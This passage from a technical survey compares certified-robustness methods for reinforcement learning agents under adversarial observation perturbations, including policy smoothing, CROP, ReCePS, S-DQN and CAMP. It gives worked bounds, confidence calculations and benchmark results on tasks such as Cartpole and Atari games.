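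The proof's only other assumption about the environment and the agent is that the episode ends after a finite number of steps. It doesn't need the Markov property, which holds when the next state depends only on the current state and action, because each token's probability cancels even when the token depends on the entire transcript so far. The theorem therefore covers environments with hidden state, agents with long memories, and actions that are either discrete choices or continuous quantities such as acceleration.

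### Performance under noise

The success rate $p$ in the theorem is that of the smoothed agent, so it includes failures caused by the noise. More noise strengthens the guarantee by reducing $B/\sigma$, but usually also weakens it by reducing $p$. For $B=0.1$, an agent with $p=0.9$ at $\sigma=0.1$ has a guaranteed success rate of 0.61. Doubling the noise to $\sigma=0.2$ improves the guarantee only if the agent still succeeds more than 78% of the time.

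Smoothing noise greatly reduces some agents' reward even without an attack. Sun and colleagues tested agents trained with deep Q-learning, a standard method for video games, on three Atari games. On a normalised scale, adding the noise cut an ordinary agent's average reward from 1.00 to 0.42, and cut the averages of three agents trained to resist attacks from 0.87–0.95 to 0.25–0.35. Agents trained with PPO, another common method, lost much less on two simulated walking tasks, where the ordinary agent's average fell from 0.87 to 0.78.

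Sun and colleagues added the noise only after training, whereas Kumar and colleagues also add it during training. The drop for the Q-learning agents therefore mainly shows what happens when an agent meets unfamiliar noise, although Sun and colleagues treat these results as a failure of earlier smoothing methods, including policy smoothing. They avoided most of the loss by training a network to remove noise from the observation before the agent uses it, which brought the ordinary agent's reward back to 0.99.

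Training with noise doesn't fully remove the compromise. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that a smoothed agent's certified return is still well below what the same agent can earn without noise, and that it falls quickly as the budget grows. They argue that training with Gaussian noise alone doesn't produce the best certificates because it doesn't directly optimize for a large tolerated budget.

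If the noise lowers performance too much, a designer may leave it out when the system is in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested smoothing on a task in which several agents must find routes at the same time, and reports that $\sigma=0.10$ reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore recommends using the policies without noise, and treats the smoothing certificate only as a check on how smoothly they respond to small changes. A certificate for a smoothed policy doesn't apply to the same policy without noise, because the proof relies on noise being added at every step.

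## Other certificates and the adversaries they cover

Policy smoothing certifies the total reward of an agent that acts on noisy observations, against an adversary with a Euclidean budget for the whole episode. Other certificates cover single decisions, other kinds of budget or other measures of performance. Their proofs differ in whether the adversary may react to the agent's earlier random choices, and some papers leave this unspecified.

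### Q-values and single actions

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2020) presents a defence called CARRL. As Li and colleagues describe it, CARRL considers every state within a fixed distance of the observation, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that region, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose a car observes a gap of 0.5 in the traffic, and the true gap is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the network's Q-value is ten times the gap for accelerating and always 4 for braking, an ordinary agent accelerates, because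 5 is more than 4. CARRL brakes, because the Q-value for accelerating could be as low as 3.

CARRL gets these bounds by tracking the range of possible values through the layers of the network. These ranges don't capture how values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both equal an input that lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone only place it between −1 and 1. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes CARRL as suitable only for low-dimensional environments.

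The lower bound holds for every state in the region, so it covers any perturbation within the region, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary. However, these bounds don't guarantee a level of total reward, because they apply to the network's own estimates, which assume that the agent will see correct observations from the next step on.

Zhang and colleagues certify the action itself. They train the agent to keep the same preferred action under small perturbations, then prove at individual steps that it does. Each proof also covers an adaptive adversary at that step, but the proofs guarantee the total reward only if every step of the run is certified.

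CROP, short for "Certifying Robust Policies", contains three methods, and the first also certifies single actions. The agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. No perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

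can change the action. The proof shows that $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ changes by at most the length of the perturbation. An adversary can lower the best action's value and raise the runner-up's at the same time, so the gap between them can close twice as fast, which explains the factor of ½.

If Q-values lie between 0 and 10 and the two best averages are 8 and 6, the radius is $0.29\,\sigma$. With a range of 0 to 100, the same averages would give only $0.07\,\sigma$. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sampled runs and clip any Q-value outside it, which keeps the certificate valid even when the estimate is poor.

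Sampling error also limits the method. With 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, the top two averages must differ by at least 2.4% of the range before the method certifies any radius. The theorem applies to exact averages, but the agent in use has only sampled ones. Near the edge of the radius, the top two averages may be almost equal, so sampling error could change the action.

### Searching through changed actions

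CROP's search method turns these radii into a bound on total reward. It also computes how large a perturbation must be before the policy could choose its third-best action, its fourth-best and so on, and then follows every sequence of actions that the adversary might cause. The method requires a finite set of actions and a deterministic environment, and it assumes that the perturbation at each step has size at most $\varepsilon$.

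Consider a game with two decisions. The agent normally goes left both times and earns 10. Its certified radii are:

| Situation | Normal action | Perturbations below this length cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0.03 |
| After going left | left | 0.05 |
| After going right | left | 0.01 |

Going left and then right earns 6, going right and then left earns 8, and going right twice earns 2. For $\varepsilon$ below 0.03, the guarantee is 10. At 0.03, the adversary might make the agent go right on its first move, into a state that never appears in the clean run, where a perturbation of 0.01 might change the next action too. The guarantee therefore drops directly from 10 to 2.

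The algorithm starts with the clean run at $\varepsilon=0$ and keeps a queue of the lengths at which new branches open. It takes the smallest length, explores the new branches to the end, records the lowest total reward, and moves on to the next length. If no reward is negative, it can abandon a branch as soon as the reward collected there reaches the lowest total found so far. It also reuses results for states it has already explored, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the state's dimension.

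Wu and colleagues don't discuss adaptive adversaries for this method, but the search appears to cover them. It includes every action that any permitted perturbation could cause in every state the agent could reach, so an adaptive adversary can only choose among paths already in the tree. Adapting also gains the adversary little, because the environment and the exactly averaged policy are both deterministic. But each radius holds only with a stated confidence, so a guarantee for the whole tree needs a confidence level that accounts for possible errors at any node.

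### Whole noisy trajectories

CROP's remaining method concerns a different agent, which acts on one noisy copy of each observation, as in policy smoothing. It joins the perturbations of an $H$-step episode into one long vector. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per step, this vector has length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. If the total reward $J$ always lies between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, its mean under attack is at least

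$$\mathbb E[J]-(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}.$$

This bound is very loose. When $\varepsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, it subtracts 80% of the possible range of rewards. For an agent that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, it gives a guaranteed mean of only 0.10, compared with 0.61 from the policy smoothing bound.

Wu and colleagues therefore prefer a bound on percentiles. The $p$-th percentile of the reward under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile without an attack, where

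$$p'=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\Big).$$

When $\varepsilon\sqrt H=\sigma$, the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the scores without an attack. Bounding the median under larger attacks requires lower percentiles, which are hard to estimate from a limited number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the method can bound the median only when $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ is below about $3.4\,\sigma$.

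Both proofs fix the vector of perturbations before averaging over the noise. An adaptive adversary chooses later perturbations after seeing earlier noise, so neither proof covers it. The bounds still hold, because the policy smoothing theorem applies to the same agent and allows every adaptive adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. The percentile formula is a rearrangement of that theorem, and the bound on the mean is weaker than the theorem's.

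### Distances between distributions of trajectories

An attack changes how likely each trajectory is. If every permitted attack changes these probabilities by a limited amount, the lowest mean reward under any change of that size is a certificate. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, measure the change with an $f$-divergence,

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p}\Big[f\Big(\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\Big)\Big],$$

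where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of trajectories $\tau$ without and with the attack, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. One example is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event.

Suppose an agent scores 10 with probability 50%, 5 with probability 30% and 0 with probability 20%, for a mean of 6.5. A total variation distance of 0.2 lets the adversary move 20% of the probability from one score to another. The adversary does the most damage by moving it from 10 to 0, which lowers the mean to 4.5.

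In general, there are infinitely many distributions $q$ to consider. Mu and colleagues use convex duality to reduce the search to two numbers. If $D$ is the permitted distance, the lowest mean reward is

$$\max_{\nu>0,\ \eta}\ \nu\Big[\eta-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p}\,f^*\Big(\eta+D-\frac{J(\tau)}{\nu}\Big)\Big],\qquad f^*(x)=\max_{y>0}\,\big(xy-f(y)\big).$$

The expectation involves only unattacked episodes, so the defender can estimate it by running the smoothed agent. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose $\nu$ and $\eta$, then 10,000 new ones to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence. A poor choice of $\nu$ and $\eta$ weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it.

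They argue that this is at least as tight as policy smoothing, which bounds the probability of each score separately. That can be true only when the number of thresholds is limited or the confidence intervals are wider. In an environment where one noise coordinate determines the whole score and larger values always give lower scores, an adversary that shifts this coordinate by $B$ attains the policy smoothing bound at every threshold at once, so no valid method that uses only the scores can do better. In the example above, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to $B\approx0.51\,\sigma$, and the policy smoothing bound gives a mean of about 4.7, slightly more than 4.5. For Euclidean budgets, Mu and colleagues use a different divergence with a tunable parameter, which can narrow the gap but not reverse it.

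Mu and colleagues present their certificate as covering adaptive adversaries. However, "to simplify the analysis", they put the entire budget into one coordinate of the first perturbation. This adversary acts only once, before the agent has drawn any noise, so it has nothing to react to. They follow the policy smoothing paper in this step, but that paper proved its reduction for probabilities of success, and a claim about distances between trajectories needs its own argument.

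The Euclidean certificate covers adaptive adversaries because the simulator from Gaussian differential privacy builds the whole episode from a single Gaussian number. Processing that number can't increase any $f$-divergence, so the distributions of attacked and unattacked episodes are no further apart than the two Gaussians they are built from, even if the adversary reacts at every step.

### Other budgets

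Mu and colleagues also certify budgets in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates at all steps. With Gaussian noise, this extension adds little. A perturbation's Euclidean length never exceeds its $\ell_1$ length, so the policy smoothing bound for a Euclidean budget of $B$ already applies to an $\ell_1$ budget of $B$. The bound is also the best possible for both norms, because its worst-case attack changes a single coordinate and so has the same length in either norm.

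A more substantial extension covers attacks on actions, where the budget is the number of actions the adversary may change in an episode. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking an action other than its preferred one. Suppose there are two actions and the agent follows its preference 80% of the time. If the adversary reverses the preference before this random choice, the probability of either action changes by a factor of at most 4. Reversing $k$ preferences multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $4^k$, so a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 4% with one reversal and 64% with three.

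This simple bound also holds if the adversary reacts, because at most $k$ steps of any episode contribute a factor. Mu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which averages over such ratios instead of taking the largest. They don't specify in their theorem whether the adversary may choose later steps to attack based on earlier random actions. The randomness offers no comparable protection against an adversary that replaces the agent's action after the agent has randomly chosen it.

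Li and colleagues apply the same duality to a risk-averse measure of reward, the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\,\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta J}\big],\qquad \beta<0.$$

For small $\beta$ this is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so when $\beta$ is negative, this certificate gives occasional failures more weight than one for the mean does. If an agent scores 20 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 18, but its utility for $\beta=-0.1$ is about 15.1. When an attack with $B=\sigma$ lowers the success probability to 0.61, the mean falls to 12.2 and the utility to 7.5.

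Li and colleagues assume that the adversary changes only the first observation, reasoning that the effects carry over to the rest of the episode. As with ReCePS, their own proof doesn't cover adaptive adversaries, but the privacy argument does for $\ell_1$ and Euclidean budgets, the two they use in their experiments.

The framework is stated for every $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p\ge1$, but above $p=2$ the assumption excludes stronger attacks. With an $\ell_4$ budget of $B$, an adversary can change one coordinate by $B$ at the first step, or by $B/2$ at each of 16 steps, since $16\times(1/2)^4=1$. The first attack has a Euclidean length of $B$ and the second has a length of $2B$. For $B=\sigma$ and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the longer attack lowers the policy smoothing guarantee from 0.61 to 0.24, a drop that a certificate based on the first observation alone would not reflect.

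### Models that read a short window

Some neural networks make predictions about a stream without influencing it. A speech detector, for example, may repeatedly classify the last half-second of sound. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) certifies such models when each prediction uses only the last $w$ items. Unlike the streaming algorithms in earlier sections, these models don't have to summarise the whole stream in a small memory.

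The model adds Gaussian noise to each item and makes one prediction per window. Each prediction gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The certificate concerns the average score over the whole stream. The adversary may change some items more than others, as long as the average Euclidean length of the perturbations is at most $\varepsilon$.

The proof begins with one window. Replacing one clean item with its perturbed version, a distance $d$ away, changes the expected score by at most the total variation distance between the two noisy versions:

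$$\psi(d)=2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

Replacing the items of the window one at a time therefore changes the expected score by at most the sum of $w$ such terms. Each item appears in at most $w$ windows, so over a stream of $t$ items the scores change by a total of at most $w\sum_i\psi(d_i)$. Dividing by $t$ gives $w$ times the average of $\psi(d_i)$. Because $\psi$ is concave, that average is largest when all perturbations have the same length, so

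$$\text{loss of average score}\ \le\ w\,\psi(\varepsilon).$$

The length of the stream has cancelled out. These are the largest possible losses in percentage points:

| Average perturbation | $w=2$ | $w=5$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,\sigma$ | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| $0.25\,\sigma$ | 20 | 50 | 99 |
| $0.5\,\sigma$ | 39 | 99 | no guarantee |

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. For Gaussian noise, treating the window as one long input improves it to $\psi(w\varepsilon)$, since the Euclidean length of the combined perturbation is at most the sum of the separate lengths. With $w=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.2\,\sigma$, this lowers the bound on the loss from 80 to 68 points.

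The same formula provably holds for an adversary that can perturb an item again in every window where it appears. The budget $\varepsilon$ is then the average over all $w$ versions of every item.

The paper calls its adversary adaptive because it can divide its budget unevenly and wait for important moments. But the proof treats the perturbed items as fixed when it averages over the noise, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation may depend on earlier noise. A small change to the argument allows this dependence when each item is perturbed once. If everything before an item is held fixed, including the noise, the adversary's next perturbation is a fixed vector and adds at most $\psi$ of its length to the bound. Averaging over all possible histories then gives $w\,\psi(\varepsilon)$ again. This requires that the model draw each item's noise after the adversary has perturbed that item, and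 that the original stream not depend on the model's predictions.

### Speech and activity recognition

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on two tasks with $w=2$. In the first, a network had to recognise the spoken digits zero to nine in long recordings with background noise, or report that there was no digit. Each item was a quarter of a second of audio, or 4,000 samples. In the second, a network had to recognise six activities, such as walking and lying down, from motion sensors. Each item was five seconds of readings from six channels, or 1,500 numbers.

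The networks withstood a lot of noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.8 for speech inputs, which ran from 0 to 1, and from 4 to 10 for sensor readings, which had a standard deviation of 1. At the highest noise levels, the formula limits the loss to 8 percentage points for an average perturbation of 0.08 for speech and 1 for the sensors. Spread evenly over an item, a perturbation of that size changes each audio sample by about 0.001 and each sensor reading by about 0.03. The limit rises to 39 points for perturbations five times as large. The guarantees therefore cover very slight changes to many numbers, or larger changes to a few.

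The test attack was greedy. At each step it tried 15 perturbation sizes to find the smallest that caused a wrong prediction, and used it only if the average stayed within the budget. The smoothed networks always scored above their certificates under this attack. The attack did much more damage when the adversary could perturb every window separately. These results are consistent with the theorem, but a greedy attack may be far from the worst case. Certificates were stronger for smaller windows, as the formula predicts.

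### Why agents don't get the same benefit

A certificate for a whole episode weakens with length because perturbations can have lasting effects and accumulate. With a limit of $0.1\,\sigma$ per step, policy smoothing guarantees almost nothing after 1,600 steps for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. For a predictor with $w=2$ that is right 90% of the time, the same limit leaves a guaranteed average accuracy of 82% on a stream of any length, because each perturbation affects at most two predictions before it leaves the window. The measure of success also matters, because one error can make an entire episode fail, while a few errors barely change an average over a long stream.

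Even when an agent acts only on its current observation, and so has a window of one, its early mistakes can affect later rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors at the first step and then earns 1 at each of 1,000 steps if it chose correctly. Noise makes it choose wrongly 10% of the time. An adversary that perturbs only the first observation, by $\sigma$, can reduce the average reward from 0.9 to 0.61. The perturbation averages only $0.001\,\sigma$ over the episode, so the window formula would give a maximum loss of just 0.0004.

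The proof for predictors fails here because it compares a clean item with a perturbed version of the same item. Once an agent has gone through the wrong door, its true observations differ from those of the clean run, and the adversary's budget doesn't limit that difference. The environment's state depends on past actions, so earlier perturbations can affect later observations even when the policy has no memory. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Efroni and colleagues showing that agents can do nearly as well as possible in several tasks with only a few past observations, but this limits how much the agent needs to remember, not how long its past actions affect the environment.

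The benefit returns if the environment's memory is also limited, as in a game that restarts every $k$ steps with nothing carried over. Each reward then depends on at most $k$ noisy observations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the window argument bounds the loss of average reward per step by $k\,\psi(\varepsilon)$. This bound is useful only for short rounds. With 100 steps per round, it already allows a loss of 0.4 at an average perturbation of $0.01\,\sigma$.

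### The certificates compared

In the table, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

| Certificate | Quantity certified | Budget | Adaptive adversary covered? | Effect of length | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | estimated Q-values | per step | yes, at each step | no bound on total reward | discrete |
| Zhang and colleagues | one action | per step | yes, at each step | total reward only if every step passes | discrete |
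| Wu and colleagues, radius | one action | per step, Euclidean | yes, at each step | total reward only if every step passes | discrete |
| Wu and colleagues, search | lowest total reward | per step, Euclidean | apparently, though the paper doesn't discuss it | the search can grow exponentially | discrete, in a deterministic environment |
| Wu and colleagues, trajectories | mean or percentile of total reward | per step, Euclidean | not by its own proof, but by the policy smoothing theorem | weakens with $\sqrt H$ | discrete in the paper, but the proof allows any |
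| Mu and colleagues, observations | mean total reward | episode, Euclidean or $\ell_1$ | claimed but analysed for one perturbation; follows from privacy theory | none for a fixed episode budget | discrete or continuous |
| Mu and colleagues, actions | mean total reward | number of changed actions | the theorem doesn't specify | depends on the number of changes | discrete |
| Li and colleagues | exponential utility of total reward | episode, $\ell_p$ | not by its own proof; follows from privacy theory for $\ell_1$ and Euclidean budgets | none for a fixed $\ell_1$ or Euclidean budget | discrete in the experiments |
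| Kumar and colleagues, sliding window | average score of predictions | average per item | the proof doesn't settle it, but a small change covers one perturbation per item | none; the loss grows with the window | predictions that don't affect later inputs |

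## Certificates computed on benchmark tasks

The policy smoothing theorem turns an agent's success rate without an attack into a guaranteed success rate under attack. To apply it, the defender must know how often the agent reaches each score while acting on noisy observations. No formula gives these probabilities for a neural network playing a game, so the defender estimates them by running the agent many times.

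### From sampled episodes to a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues compute a certificate in five steps:

1. They run the smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes without an attack and record each total reward.
2. For every threshold $x$, they calculate the fraction $\hat p(x)$ of episodes with a total reward of at least $x$.
3. They subtract a margin $m$ from each fraction to allow for sampling error.
4. They apply the theorem's formula to each result, for the chosen budget $B$.
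5. They add up the results over all thresholds.

If rewards are never negative, the guaranteed average is

$$\int_0^\infty \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat p(x)-m\big)-\frac B\sigma\Big)\,dx,$$

where thresholds with $\hat p(x)\le m$ contribute nothing. The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With $N$ episodes and probability at least $1-\alpha$, every fraction is within

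$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

of the true probability, at all thresholds simultaneously. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, $m$ is 0.0136. Halving it takes four times as many episodes.

In an earlier example, an agent scores at least 1 with probability 0.99, at least 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.5, which gave a guaranteed average of 1.68 for $B=\sigma$. If those figures are fractions of 10,000 sampled episodes, the margin lowers them to 0.976, 0.886 and 0.486, and the guarantee becomes $0.84+0.58+0.15=1.57$. Most of the loss is in the first term, which falls from 0.91 to 0.84, because the theorem's guarantee rises most steeply when the probability is near 1.

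Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, allows a better estimate. The agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so its total reward is at least $t$ exactly when it survives to step $t$. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate 200 survival rates separately, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence interval for a proportion. They calculate each at 99.975% confidence so that all 200 hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. If the agent survives to some step in 9,900 of 10,000 episodes, this method gives a survival rate of at least about 98.6%, compared with 97.6% from the DKW inequality. For $B=\sigma$, the guaranteed survival rates are 88% and 84%, respectively. In practice, the method improved the Cartpole certificates slightly.

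### What the confidence level covers

The 95% confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sampled episodes were unusually good. Steps 4 and 5 are exact calculations, so one set of episodes gives a certificate for every budget, and the whole curve holds with 95% confidence. But each noise level needs its own episodes. A defender who certifies five noise levels at 95% confidence and then picks the best one has up to a 25% chance that at least one curve is wrong. Certifying each level at 99% would reduce this to at most 5%.

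A certificate bounds an average over many episodes, so if the certified reward in Cartpole is 150, individual runs may still end much earlier. The bound also applies only to the trained network that produced the samples, with the same noise, distribution of starting positions and episode length. Retraining the agent or changing the rules of the game requires a new set of episodes.

### The first certified agents

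Kumar and colleagues certified agents on four tasks. The agents for Cartpole, Pong and Freeway used deep Q-learning, and the one for Mountain Car used a related method for continuous actions.

| Task | New observation at each step | Length of an episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers describing the cart and pole | up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| One-round Pong | 84 × 84 grey image | around 100 steps | 1 for winning the point |
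| Freeway | 84 × 84 grey image | 250 steps | 1 for each crossing of a busy road |
| Mountain Car | position and velocity | up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal in time |

Atari games are normally deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves, ignore the screen, and be immune to every observation attack. To rule this out, the experiments used versions of the games that randomly repeat the agent's previous action.

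In Pong and Cartpole, the certified reward of the smoothed agent was higher than the reward of an undefended agent under a practical attack. This is strong evidence that smoothing made these agents more robust. The certificate covers every attack within the budget, so a better attack could only widen the difference, apart from sampling error. The paper doesn't claim the same result for Freeway or Mountain Car. The smoothed agents may be more robust there too, but the certificates don't prove it.

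In Cartpole, the size of the advantage depended partly on how many observations the undefended agent read. The main experiment used agents that read the last five observations. An undefended agent that read only the current observation was much harder to attack, probably because it had 4 inputs instead of 20. The certified score of a smoothed single-observation agent exceeded the undefended single-observation agent's score under attack only for large perturbations.

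For a full game of Pong, the certified score was no higher than the undefended agent's score under attack. One reason is that the theorem makes no use of the fact that the points barely affect each other. Kumar and colleagues also explain the failure in terms of noise. Suppose an adversary needs a budget of 0.2 to disrupt one point. Disrupting every point of a 25-point game then takes $0.2\sqrt{25}=1$. With a noise level of $\sigma=0.2$, the budget for one point is $\sigma$, but the budget for the full game is $5\,\sigma$, for which the certificate guarantees practically nothing. Restoring the original ratio would require $\sigma=1$, but the agent has to see the ball in every frame, so it tolerates no more noise in a long game than in a short one.

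### Cleaning up the noise: S-DQN and S-PPO

Sun and colleagues built the S-DQN agent to recover the reward lost to noise. They start with a Q-network that has already learned the game and train only the denoiser, a network placed in front of it to remove noise from the image. Training penalizes both the difference between the denoised image and the original and the error in the Q-values computed from the denoised image. The Q-value penalty may help preserve small but important details, such as the ball in Pong.

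The S-DQN experiments used the Atari games Pong and Freeway with $\sigma=0.1$ and RoadRunner with $\sigma=0.05$. Training the denoiser took about 12 hours, in addition to the time needed to train the original Q-network. The robust training method of Zhang and colleagues took 40 hours on the same hardware.

S-DQN also fixes a weakness in Wu and colleagues' single-action radius, which shrinks as the range of possible Q-values grows. In S-DQN, each noisy copy votes for one action, so the scores always lie between 0 and 1. If 100 copies all vote for the same action and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 0.116, whatever the scale of the Q-values.

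S-PPO is the version for continuous actions. It needs no denoiser because PPO agents tolerate noise better. At each step, in both training and use, it takes the median of the actions the network proposes for many noisy copies of the observation. On two simulated walking tasks with $\sigma=0.2$, its average normalised reward without an attack was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary PPO agent. Because PPO training varies a lot from run to run, Sun and colleagues trained each type of agent 15 times and reported the median one.

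With continuous actions, even a tiny perturbation may change the action slightly, but the change in the median is bounded. If the perturbation is at most $\sigma/2$, the median of each action component stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the values proposed without an attack. This bound is useful only if those percentiles are close together.

Sun and colleagues certify a percentile of the total reward, as Wu and colleagues do, using 1,000 episodes. To bound the median score under an attack with $B=\sigma$, for example, they would take roughly the 137th lowest of the 1,000 unattacked scores. For $B=2\,\sigma$ they would take about the 18th lowest, and for $B=3\,\sigma$ the lowest.

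S-DQN and S-PPO had higher certified bounds than earlier types of agent with smoothing added. Those agents had not trained with smoothing noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much S-DQN or S-PPO improves on policy smoothing as Kumar and colleagues applied it. The certificates also apply only to versions that use one noisy copy per step, which may earn less reward than the full agents when there is no attack.

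### Training for a larger certified budget: CAMP

Training with Gaussian noise gives a network no incentive to tolerate a larger perturbation budget, so Wang and colleagues designed CAMP to add that incentive. The perturbation needed to change an action grows with the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values, so CAMP penalises the network when this gap is too small.

Adding the penalty directly to deep Q-learning made the network overestimate Q-values, so Wang and colleagues train two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. The primary network, which becomes the finished agent, is trained with the gap penalty to imitate the reference network's choice of actions. The reference network serves as a check that the preferred action is better than the runner-up, since widening the gap in favour of a bad action would make the agent choose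 that action more consistently.

The connection between wider gaps and a higher certified reward is approximate, but the certificates don't depend on it. Wang and colleagues certify the trained agents by running 10,000 noisy games and applying policy smoothing, which is valid for any training method. Their tasks included Highway, a driving simulator, and Bank Heist, an Atari game with 18 possible actions. The Atari games lasted at most 250 frames. The table compares CAMP with ordinary training on noisy observations. For the Atari games, $\sigma$ and $B$ are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

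| Task | Noise $\sigma$ | Effect of CAMP on the certified reward | GPU hours with CAMP | GPU hours without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one observation | 0.2 to 1.0 | higher at every noise level | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Cartpole, five observations | 0.2 to 1.0 | higher at every noise level; doubled at $\sigma=0.4$ for $B$ from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | much higher at every noise level | 13.8 | 7.0 |
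| One-round Pong | 0.05 and 0.1 | small gain, clearest for $B$ from 0.04 to 0.25 | 27.9 | 12.7 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | small gain, clearest for $B$ from 0.15 to 0.4 | 29.8 | 14.6 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | small gain, clearest for $B$ up to 0.3 | 20.1 | 19.6 |

CAMP had little effect on reward in training without noise. In Cartpole with five observations, for example, the agent trained with CAMP averaged 195.8 out of 200, compared with 199.5 for the agent trained ordinarily.

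The improvement is probably real in Cartpole and Highway, where it appeared at every noise level, but its exact size is uncertain. In most tasks CAMP used about twice as much computing time as the baseline. The baseline results also differed from those Kumar and colleagues had published for the same method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences in the software library and the scale of pixel values. They also warn that deep Q-learning can be highly unstable, and that agents trained on different graphics cards may vary in quality. A certificate is valid for the specific agent tested, but a fair comparison of two training methods requires several agents trained with each.

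CAMP's results also show the advantage of certifying total reward instead of single actions. The training widened the smallest gap between the top two Q-values, but over 10,000 games of Cartpole, every CAMP agent's smallest gap was still at most about 0.0002. At a step with so small a gap, almost any perturbation might change the action, so a certificate that required every action to stay the same would guarantee almost nothing. The certified total reward nevertheless rose substantially.

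### Risk-averse agents

Li and colleagues, who certify a risk-averse measure of reward, also varied how risk-averse their agents were during training. More risk aversion raised the certified bound up to a point, then lowered it. Three hypothetical agents show how this can happen. The least risk-averse agent scores 20 with probability 0.9, the next scores 17 with probability 0.99, and the most risk-averse scores 11 with probability 0.999. Each scores 0 otherwise.

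| Agent | Average without attack | Guaranteed average, $B=\sigma$ | Guaranteed average, $B=3\,\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 18.0 | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| Careful | 16.8 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Timid | 11.0 | 10.8 | 5.9 |

For $B=\sigma$, the careful agent has the best guarantee. The timid agent is even more reliable, but it gives up too much reward. For $B=3\,\sigma$, the timid agent is the best of the three, so the right amount of risk aversion depends on the budget the defender wants to withstand.

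### Choosing the noise level

The defender faces a similar choice with noise, and the best level again depends on the budget. Suppose that an agent succeeds 99% of the time with $\sigma=0.1$, 95% with $\sigma=0.2$ and 70% with $\sigma=0.4$. Its guaranteed success rates are:

| Noise | $B=0$ | $B=0.1$ | $B=0.2$ | $B=0.4$ | $B=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.1$ | 99% | 91% | 63% | 5% | 0% |
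| $\sigma=0.2$ | 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| $\sigma=0.4$ | 70% | 61% | 51% | 32% | 7% |

The lowest noise level is best for small budgets, and the middle level is best for medium budgets. The highest is best only at $B=0.8$, where no noise level guarantees much. Once noise seriously harms performance, adding more rarely produces a useful certificate.

The first column shows how much performance the defence loses when nobody attacks, a loss that occurs in every episode. S-DQN and CAMP are both designed to improve all the results in the table by raising the success rate at a given noise level.

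### Episodes and computing time

The number of sampled episodes also limits the budget a defender can certify. The theorem guarantees a success rate of one half under a budget of $4\,\sigma$ only if the unattacked agent fails less than about once in 32,000 episodes. A sample of 10,000 episodes is too small to confirm such a low failure rate, even if all of them succeed. The table shows how many consecutive successes are needed for 95% confidence. The times assume 0.4 seconds per episode, about what Kumar and colleagues report for one-round Pong on a single graphics card.

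| Budget | Consecutive successes needed to guarantee 50% | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| $2\,\sigma$ | about 130 | 1 minute |
| $3\,\sigma$ | about 2,200 | 15 minutes |
| $4\,\sigma$ | about 95,000 | 11 hours |
| $5\,\sigma$ | about 10 million | 48 days |

These are the best cases, since a single failure means the defender needs a longer run. For $5\,\sigma$, more computing time wouldn't be enough, because the agent would also have to be almost perfectly reliable under noise.

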